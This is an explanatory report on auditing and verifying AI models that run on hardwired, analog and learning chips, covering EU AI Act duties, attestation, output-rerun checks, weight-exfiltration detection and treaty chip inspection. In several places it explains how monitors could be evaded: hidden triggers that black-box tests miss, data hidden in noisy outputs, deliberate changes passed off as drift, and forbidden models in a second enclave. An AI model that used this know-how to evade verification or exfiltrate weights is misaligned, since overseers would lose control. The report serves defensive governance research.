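Black-box tests can miss a hidden trigger if no test input contains it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. White-box methods find such problems more reliably, but many need gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in an input or a weight. A chip built only to run a model, like Taalas's HC1, has no circuits for computing gradients, so the auditor would compute them on a GPU, using the master copy of the weights.

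An owner who fears leaks can give auditors what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. The auditors can run any analysis through an interface but can't copy the weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because black-box tests show how the system behaves. That is a good reason to test the finished chip even when the master copy is available.

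### Counting operations on a spiking chip

Kashif and colleagues define the unit in legal compute thresholds as operations per second, which measures a chip's speed. The AI Act counts the total operations used to train a model, and that total stays the same whichever chip later runs the model. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a model with 8 billion weights would reach the Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations only after training on about 208 trillion tokens. Kashif and colleagues also cite the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

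The claim is stronger for models trained on spiking hardware, but regulators can count those operations too if they agree on a rule, as US export officials did in 2022. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023), a shared set of tests for neuromorphic systems, provides another such rule. Suppose four inputs each connect to three neurons, making 12 connections. If only one input sends a pulse and one of its three weights is zero, the rule counts two effective operations. Both are additions, since a single pulse needs no multiplication.

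Spiking networks don't always need fewer operations than conventional ones. In NeuroBench, a conventional network used about 7.9 million effective multiply-accumulates to recognise a spoken word in a one-second recording, while a spiking network processed the recording in 200 steps and used 73 million additions. In another task, predicting monkeys' finger movements from their brain activity, a spiking network needed 276 additions per prediction and a conventional one needed 3,836 multiply-accumulates. The networks were equally accurate for one of the two monkeys.

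The rule leaves out the computation needed to update each neuron's state. It also counts only the operations for running a network, so a legal threshold for training would need another rule to count the operations for learning.

Even with such a rule, the threshold would not cover today's learning chips. IBM's 64-core chip, at its peak speed of 63.1 trillion operations per second, would take about 5,000 years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The gap in coverage is smaller than it seems, because the threshold is meant for powerful general-purpose models. The AI Act regulates a medical device or a recruitment system according to its use, however little computation it needs. According to Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Act also lets the Commission consider other criteria for general-purpose models, including capability and deployment.

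### NorthPole runs its model from a file

The paper's main performance example is IBM's NorthPole, which does not use spikes or learn during use. Kashif and colleagues report that it generated 42 tokens per second per watt, compared with 0.58 for an Nvidia H100 GPU. This 73-fold difference overstates NorthPole's advantage in ordinary service, because NorthPole was handling 28 requests at once and the GPU only one. GPUs become much more efficient when they process requests together.

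Kashif and colleagues also suggest that NorthPole needed about 100 times fewer operations. This is implausible, because a conventional model with 3 billion weights needs roughly 3 billion multiplications per token on either chip. NorthPole saves energy largely by keeping the weights beside the arithmetic circuits. IBM can also state NorthPole's speed in operations. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) gives 115 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for a rack of 288 cards.

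To prepare its Granite 3.3 model for the chips, IBM reduced the model's 8 billion weights to 4 bits each and trained it further on eight H100 GPUs for up to two weeks. Software loads the finished model onto 84 cards when the system starts. The weights stay fixed while the model runs, and an auditor can ask for the model file at every stage.

The auditor should examine the 4-bit version as well as the original. The extra training covered up to 17 billion tokens, enough to change the model beyond the effects of rounding. The version on NorthPole averaged 56.8 over 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the original. But those benchmarks test reasoning and general ability, not whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

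### Differences between the master copy and the chip

Every working copy of a digital hardwired chip should compute the same function as the file the factory made it from. An audit of that exact file therefore covers the base model in every copy, but the auditor still has to test any adapters and filters the operator adds.

Analog chips need more testing because each one holds a slightly different version of the model's weights. On some chips, the model may refuse fewer harmful requests than the original model does, as in the simulations of Phi-3-mini.

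Finding rare bad chips takes a large sample. If the model refuses far fewer harmful requests on 1% of chips than it does when run from the weight file, a random sample of 20 chips has only an 18% chance of including a bad one. The auditor would have to test 299 chips for a 95% chance. It would be cheaper to simulate several hundred noisy copies on GPUs and check a smaller number of real chips, but this works only if the simulated errors match those in the manufactured chips.

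Drift can change a chip's behaviour after it passes its test, so the auditor's sample should also include chips that have been in service for months. An owner who seals the chips could keep a few unsealed in a guarded laboratory to find out why old chips fail.

Testing the file and a sample of chips does not show whether the other chips hold the same model. The owner would have to prove that separately.

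### Certifying a model that keeps learning

The objection is strongest for chips that learn after certification. Many spiking networks use a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which Sorrentino and colleagues describe. The rule strengthens a connection when the input neuron fires just before the neuron it feeds, and weakens it when the input neuron fires just after. Every input, including an auditor's test questions, can therefore change the weights, so the auditor has to switch learning off during the test or restore the earlier weights afterwards.

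NeuroBench shows how quickly a test result can become outdated. Its networks first learned 100 spoken words, then 100 more over ten sessions, from only five recordings of each new word. After each session, the researchers tested them on all the words learned so far.

| | Accuracy on the first 100 words, before any later learning | Average accuracy over all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 97.1% | 89.3% |
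| Spiking network | 93.5% | 75.3% |

A certificate that gave the spiking network's accuracy as 93.5% would soon mislead buyers. Part of the fall in accuracy came from replacing the final layer. Neither network could have recognised new words without this change, but it lowered the spiking network's accuracy by 9.2 percentage points before the network had learned any.

This experiment also suggests that auditors could follow some kinds of learning. Only the final layer changed, and the ten sessions used 500 one-second recordings, few enough for a device to store. An auditor with the original weights and the recordings could repeat the learning on a digital chip and check the result. On an analog chip, the repeat would differ slightly because identical pulses don't always change a cell by the same amount. Storing recordings of people's voices would also undermine the privacy that is one reason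 for learning on the device.

Kashif and colleagues say that microscopic differences between weights can alter the behaviour of an entire network. If so, even a careful copy of a learning chip could mislead an auditor. But they report no experiment showing how often this happens, and the memristor network that distinguished between bears still worked after researchers rounded its weights to six levels. Auditors would need to measure how sensitive each design is to small differences in its weights.

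The AI Act already allows for learning after sale. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system doesn't need a new assessment for changes that its provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The maker of a heart monitor could specify that only the last layer adapts, and within what limits. The monitor could run a stored set of test heartbeats every week and return to its factory settings if it made too many mistakes. The maker would find it much harder to describe the changes in advance if all the network's weights could adapt without limit.

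### What EU law requires, and from when

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the dates for general-purpose models.

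| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties for newer models |
| August 2027 | Enforcement for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

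Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date. If a model poses systemic risk, they must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report on them. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model itself when the developer's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate systemic risks.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists the access the European Commission may demand, including access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is in use. Developers must ensure that no technical constraint seriously impedes an appropriate evaluation.

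A developer that sealed its model in chips could probably satisfy much of this by giving auditors the master copy on a GPU and a chip to compare with it. A developer without a copy would be in a much weaker position, because its own choice of hardware would have created the constraint. No general-purpose model runs on such hardware yet, so the problem is still hypothetical.

The high-risk duties are more relevant to the small learning chips that exist today. Providers have to document the data they used, keep records and maintain suitable accuracy throughout the product's life. For a hardwired chip, the documentation could stay valid as long as the chip and its software stay the same. The maker of an analog chip would have to show that drift doesn't reduce accuracy too much. The maker of a device that learns from its wearer can describe the original training data but can't know in advance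 what the device will learn from.

The Digital Omnibus also leaves unclear whether learning after sale can end an older product's exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when its duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and new units of the same model share the exemption. If identical devices learn different things after leaving the factory, their weights have changed but arguably their design has not. Regulators should clarify this before the duties begin, because otherwise a maker could sell an old learning device for years without the new assessment.

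EU lawmakers have at least recognised such systems as a category. Under the Digital Omnibus, organisations that assess high-risk products can apply for approval to assess "AI systems that learn from their environment", which have their own category code. The code doesn't include a method for assessing them. The Omnibus also moved most AI requirements for robots and other machinery into machinery law. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to put the detailed rules into effect, so companies that want to build learning chips into robots don't yet know exactly what they will have to prove.

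### Energy figures, weight counters and benchmarks

Kashif and colleagues suggest that regulators require makers of chips for small devices to publish the energy used per output, instead of counting operations. They report that Intel's Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to classify a handwritten digit, while GPUs of similar accuracy use 10 to 30 millijoules. Such figures would help buyers of battery-powered devices, but energy is a poor measure of risk. In the NorthPole comparison, essentially the same model used about 0.024 joules per token on NorthPole and 1.7 on the other chip. A regulator who judged risk by energy would treat the model as far safer on NorthPole, although it could give the same dangerous answers on both chips.

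Energy figures also depend on what engineers measure. When NeuroBench compared a small Arduino computer with Xylo, a spiking chip, the Arduino drew 145 times as much power while classifying sounds. But the Arduino figure covered the whole board, while the Xylo figure covered only the chip. Subtracting each device's idle power reduced the ratio to 61.

Another proposal is aimed directly at learning. A chip would raise a flag whenever it changed a weight, and publish the ratio

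weight-change ratio = weights changed during a period ÷ total weights

If 50 of 10,000 weights changed, the ratio of changed weights to total weights would be 0.5%. A sudden rise in this ratio could reveal unexpected learning or tampering without exposing the weights. The system could then restrict the model until someone checks it.

The ratio doesn't show how much the changes matter. In a network with a million weights, the final layer might have only 1,000. Replacing that layer could change every answer, but the ratio would be 0.1%. The ratio would also miss drift in an analog chip, because no learning rule causes it. The ratio would be a useful alarm if the device also ran regular behavioural tests.

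NeuroBench measures accuracy, speed and resource use on tasks such as recognising words, detecting cars and pedestrians, and classifying background sounds. It doesn't test whether a model has dangerous abilities or how it responds to deliberate manipulation, so Kashif and colleagues overstate its coverage when they describe it as a kind of system-level audit. Yik and colleagues also haven't yet defined all of NeuroBench's measurements for analog hardware. Its word-learning task is still a good pattern for certification, because it tests old and new abilities after every round of learning.

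The most useful proposal is to classify systems by whether their weights are fixed, held in analog form or still changing. Regulators could then audit a spiking chip with fixed weights much as they audit a model on a GPU, and reserve extra tests for systems that need them, including GPU models that keep learning.

Kashif and colleagues also want chips to have built-in safeguards, such as protected audit logs, which would help investigators reconstruct what a device had learned before an accident. But the Commission can require a developer to disable logging of its evaluators' work, so that the developer can't see what they are testing. Chip designers would have to allow logging to be disabled for an authorised evaluator without letting the device's owner switch it off.

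## Verifying what a chip runs when the parties distrust each other

The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights and fine a developer that refuses. Two rival governments that agreed to limit AI would have no such power over each other, and each would suspect the other of cheating. They would need evidence they could trust even if the owner of the chips was lying.

Gloria Z (2026) looks for evidence of this kind in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. She wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has drafted a treaty to restrict AI development. She trusts physical limits more than promises. For example, a robot that can lift only five kilograms is unlikely to hurt anyone, even if its safety training fails. The AI equivalent would be a chip that can run only one approved model because that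 model's weights are fused into its metal.

Gloria Z calls such chips "theoretically possible" but too restrictive for industry, because they need a bespoke manufacturing process, developers keep changing the architecture of their best models, and operators want to move computing power between models as demand shifts. The manufacturing objection is weaker than she suggests, since Taalas had unveiled the HC1 four months earlier, and only two of its metal layers have to change for each model. The flexibility objection is stronger, because a company that releases a new model every few months doesn't want chips that run only the old one. She therefore turns to programmable chips that can prove what they are running.

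### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read the data inside it or secretly change the program. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have built private AI services on TEEs, and Nvidia's H100 GPU has a similar mode.

The protection starts with isolation. The processor blocks other programs from the protected memory, or encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, so the operator sees only scrambled values. As the machine starts, the processor also takes a measurement, a running record of the software it loads:

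new measurement = hash(old measurement, hash of the next program)

Changing a single bit of any program completely changes the final measurement. The software can include the model's weight file in this chain.

A remote party needs proof that a measurement came from a genuine chip, so the manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip and certifies the key. The chip can then use the key to sign a statement of its measurement, called an attestation. Whoever requests the attestation supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in what it signs, so the operator can't replay an old attestation. A developer could keep its weights encrypted and release the decryption key only after checking the attestation.

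An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that the software is safe or that the measurement covers everything important. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's system in which the security firm Trail of Bits stressed that a setting left out of the measurement can undo the protection.

An attestation also covers only one protected area, so the operator could run a forbidden model in a second one on the same chip and the first attestation would still be true. In her example, 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, could reach the MIRI treaty's strict training threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 100 days.

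### Trusting the maker of the chip

Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem. An auditor can read published source code and build the same program from it, but can't easily check that a finished processor contains only the circuits its maker describes. If the processor's isolation has a secret weakness, its attestation may be worthless.

Anyone who controls a manufacturer's certification system could also approve a fake key and produce valid statements for a chip that doesn't exist. A bank renting cloud servers can reasonably trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia not to do this, but China's government would have less reason to trust these American companies in a treaty with the United States.

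Open chip designs would help. OpenTitan and Caliptra publish them for the security parts of a processor, and some commercial products already use parts built from open designs. Gloria Z is optimistic that makers can fix most weaknesses in TEEs, but thinks it is still unsettled who should create and certify the keys. One possibility is to derive a chip's identity from its physical irregularities, using the unclonable functions described earlier.

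### Attesting to weights outside digital memory

Attestation was designed for software that a chip loads. *Security layers and related services within the Horizon Europe NEUROPULS project* (2023) describes plans to extend it to a neuromorphic accelerator that computes with light. The verifier keeps a correct copy of the device's memory and a model of its unclonable function. The device has to return a hash within a time limit too short for it to hide altered memory. This confirms the contents of digital memory, but an analog array has no exact contents to hash.

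Suppose a cell should hold 64 units but reads as 63 today and 66 next month. Both readings may be good enough for the model, but they produce unrelated hashes. Rounding to coarse steps helps only partly, because some cells lie close to a boundary between steps. If one cell in 10,000 crosses a boundary, a core with 65,536 weights has six or seven changed values, and a single changed value is enough to change the hash.

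The chip could instead sign a record of the file written to it and of every later write. That record would show what the cells were supposed to hold, but not what they hold after drift or damage. The irregularities that prevent an exact hash may also help to identify the chip, so an analog chip's identity could be easier to prove than its weights.

A hardwired chip loads no weights when it starts, so the usual measurement would cover only its control software and any adapters. The chip could still sign its serial number, and the factory's records could link that number to a set of masks, but the verifier would have to trust the factory. A better check would be to send the card random test inputs and compare its outputs with those of the declared model. Because the HC1 is digital, the comparison could be exact if the verifier had an accurate simulation of the chip.

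For a chip that learns in place, even an exact hash would go out of date with the next lesson.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

A verifier who doesn't trust a chip's statements can repeat some of its work. The operator logs every request and answer, and the verifier picks a few at random to run again on a trusted machine. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

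1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. A cryptographic proof could replace the rerun, but *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove one token from a model with 7 billion weights.

Rerunning a computation to check it is hard because GPUs round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because it rounds away each 4 in turn, but it computes 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. A GPU may change the order when it serves a different number of users. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same question produced 80 different answers, although the model was set to choose the most likely token every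 time.

The Token-DiFR method tolerates small differences between the operator's results and the verifier's. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, often by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the operator and the verifier start from the same seed, they get the same random numbers, so their results should differ only because of rounding.

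Suppose the operator's totals are 2.31 for "large" and 2.30 for "big", and the verifier gets 2.30 and 2.31. The operator outputs "large" where the verifier would output "big", but "large" trails by only 0.01 in the verifier's calculation. If the operator ran a different model, its word might trail by 3. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is larger than machines running the agreed model produce.

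More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The method needed at most 300 tokens of output to reliably detect an operator who had secretly reduced the weights to 4 bits. An alternative that compares compressed internal signals needed only two tokens, but the operator has to record those signals.

The standard test became less sensitive when Karvonen and colleagues accepted results from two types of GPU as honest. It could no longer reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting of one model, Qwen3-30B, though it could when both sides used the same equipment.

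*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that much of the apparent noise on GPUs is predictable. Different cards of the same type gave identical results if they used the same software, weights, division of work and batch size (the number of requests processed together). The exceptions came from a few programs that let parallel calculations add their results in whatever order they finished. Cankaya also built a program that reproduced the GPU's arithmetic on ordinary processors. For one type of layer, its output matched the GPU's on all 71 million values tested.

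Requiring an exact match prevents a cheating operator from passing off altered results as rounding errors, and it lets the parties settle disputes. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that verifies AI outputs by having several parties recompute them. It treats even a one-bit unexplained difference as a problem, because the parties could no longer tell honest differences from dishonest ones.

### An honest analog chip can look dishonest

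IBM's 64-core analog chip multiplies about as precisely as a digital chip with 3-bit or 4-bit weights. The Token-DiFR test counts a secret reduction in precision to 4 bits as cheating and detects it within 300 tokens. An honest operator using an analog chip would therefore probably fail the test if the verifier compared the chip's output with that of an exact digital version of the model. The verifier would have to accept errors of that size, and could then no longer detect an operator who had deliberately reduced the precision.

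A fairer comparison would use a group of trusted analog chips programmed with the same model. But results from mixed GPUs suggest that a wider range of legitimate outputs would hide small deviations on analog chips too. Cryptographic proofs have the same problem because they also need calculations that repeat exactly.

Noise also lets an intruder hide information in ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much stolen data could leave a compromised server this way. For Qwen3-30B, checking the answers limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information sent. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The limit depends on how closely the verifier can predict each token, so a noisier chip would let more hidden data through.

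*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a method that adds up weak evidence over many responses, so an intruder can't stay hidden by keeping each response close to normal. The method limits the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. But it assumes that honest traffic keeps behaving as it did during calibration. An analog chip's errors change as its cells drift, so the verifier would have to recalibrate, and an operator could try to pass off a deliberate change as drift.

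A digital hardwired chip should be easier to check than a GPU because its wiring fixes most of the calculation. The verifier would need a second card or an exact simulation. Cankaya could simulate Nvidia's chips because other researchers had already worked out how the chips' arithmetic units round. The Next Platform reported in February 2026 that Taalas was keeping the precise workings of its design secret. An outsider would therefore probably have to borrow a card from Taalas and trust it.

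### What a count of chips reveals

Many treaty proposals start by counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight such proposals and divide the task into three parts: stopping known facilities from breaking the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing power.

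Advanced AI chips are already hard to trace. According to Epoch AI, researchers could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to an owner, but had identified the buildings that house only 15% of them.

A count of GPUs shows how much computing an owner can do, but not which models the GPUs run. A hardwired card runs only its built-in model or an adapted version of it, so once an inspector has confirmed which model each card contains, a count of the cards shows both. This closes the gap Gloria Z found in attestation, because the owner can't secretly use 1% of the cards for another base model.

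A foundry needs new masks to make a card for a new model, so inspectors there could require a declaration for every mask set. Designers, mask makers and foundry staff would all know something about the order, which gives inspectors more people to interview.

But hidden hardwired cards could be harder to find than hidden GPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten would track chips partly through the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, which the HC1 doesn't use. They also report that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The same power would run 50,000 HC1 cards at 200 watts each, not counting cooling and other equipment. A treaty written around today's GPUs could therefore miss a very large service that runs one small model.

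### Ruling out training

A hardwired chip also can't train a new version of its base model, because training changes the weights. Such chips would suit a treaty that restricts training but lets countries keep using approved models.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find the idea of using inference-only chips for this purpose attractive, but warn that such chips may be extremely difficult or impossible to secure against a capable government. A chip that lacks some operations needed for training could pass that work to other chips or approximate it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing and testing a suitable chip would take at least two years, not including mass production.

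Fixed weights are a stronger barrier than missing operations, but they restrict only the chip that contains them. The owner could still use GPUs to distil the chip's model or train an adapter for it, so verifiers would have to monitor the owner's programmable chips too.

Programmed analog chips don't offer the same guarantee, because the owner can write a different model onto them. Chips that learn in place are designed to train the model they hold, which a ban on training would prohibit.

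Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of programmable chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow external link, which could carry text but would be too slow for efficient training across many groups. An operator could then change models without new chips, which answers Gloria Z's objection to hardwiring. But inspectors would have to make sure that nobody added a faster cable.

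### Guarantees built into or around the accelerator

Other proposals add security hardware to AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four functions: certifying what work a chip did, showing which chips are connected, confirming their location, and requiring a licence to operate. The table adds a fifth, counting operations, and compares how well each would suit unusual chips.

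| Function | Digital hardwired chip | Programmed analog chip |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the work | The base model never changes, so the record mainly covers adapters and use | The record can show which file the owner wrote, but not the exact values in the cells |
| Show which chips are connected | Useful if the model fills many chips | Useful for the same reason |
| Confirm location | Needs a protected key and a network connection | Needs the same |
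| Require a licence | Possible if the maker builds it in | Possible through the chip's digital control circuits |
| Count operations | A count of tokens would be enough | Needs a rule for counting analog operations |

Certifying the work a chip has done depends most on the chip being digital and programmable, because the software and weights must pass through memory where the hardware can record them. Licensing and location checks depend much less on how the chip computes.

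*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small licensing blocks through a chip, so that an attacker would have to disable all of them. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. The blocks would partly make up for the lack of a recall for hardwired chips, because cards would stop working when their licences ran out. The 2025 paper also suggests that later versions could license only particular weights, a restriction that hardwired chips already have.

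*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes placing a separate "guarantee processor" beside the accelerator and enclosing both in a case that reveals or responds to tampering. In the preferred version, all data going in or out passes through this processor. This design suits hardwired and analog chips best because the verifier doesn't have to trust the accelerator's internal workings. The guarantee processor could count tokens, block unapproved adapters and save a sample of the work to rerun. For an analog chip, the rerun would still match only approximately.

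For promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne want the case to disable the accelerator permanently if someone breaks in. Disabling a hardwired or phase-change chip this way would stop a thief from running the model, but not from examining the chip in a laboratory.

None of these methods is ready for a treaty. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. Building security features into leading chips could take 18 months to four years, and widespread use another four years. Devices that operators can add to existing machines would be ready sooner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining network taps, power sensors and features inside chips with interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The last three don't depend on the type of chip.

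Power sensors need particular care with in-memory chips because detailed readings from one chip could help someone recover its weights. A meter on a whole rack or building would reveal much less about the weights and could still show whether the chips were busier than their owner claimed.

### Can an inspector confirm a finished chip?

The optimistic case for verification relies on random sampling. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes supervising the factory, sending chips to randomly chosen test centres, and photographing some chips in great detail to compare them with the approved design. If inspectors examine one chip in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips. The inspected chips can go to different laboratories, so each government could use its own.

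Hardwired chips have an advantage in verification. With a design like the HC1's, governments could study the shared layers once and then examine only the two custom layers for each later model. They would still have to sample finished chips, in case the foundry had added a malicious circuit to the shared or custom layers.

The first reason for scepticism is that chips are hard to inspect thoroughly. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) explains that X-rays can reveal some irregularities, but more conclusive methods usually destroy the chip. Those methods also need expensive equipment, skilled analysts and a lot of time, so most buyers rely on quick tests of whether a chip works. Baker and colleagues list an even more basic problem as unsolved, which is how to check automatically whether a scanned layout matches the design code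 it supposedly came from.

Sampling is also poor at detecting small violations. One copy of a hardwired trillion-weight model would need about 50 of Taalas's second-generation chips. If inspectors examined one chip in a thousand, they would have a 5% chance of finding any of the 50. For a 95% chance, they would have to examine nearly 6% of all chips, which might destroy the chips examined.

Inspection also conflicts with keeping a model secret, because an inspector who can confirm every wire in the two custom layers can also copy the weights. The two governments could jointly build a scanner that reports only whether the layers match a sealed reference file, but both would have to trust the scanner. The conflict does not arise with an openly published model like Llama.

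Testing every card with random questions is cheaper than opening cards and doesn't damage them. On a digital chip, these tests would quickly expose a different model. They could miss a circuit that reacts only to a secret input, so inspectors would still need to open a sample of the cards.

Photographs of an analog chip's wiring can confirm only the blank device, because the weights are stored in the state of the cells. Rahman and Burleson's watermark columns could help identify an array, but they don't show which weights are stored beside them. To check the weights, inspectors would have to either measure the cells electrically, which would reveal a secret model, or test the chip's answers and accept an approximate match. They would also have to repeat the check whenever someone could have reprogrammed the chip.
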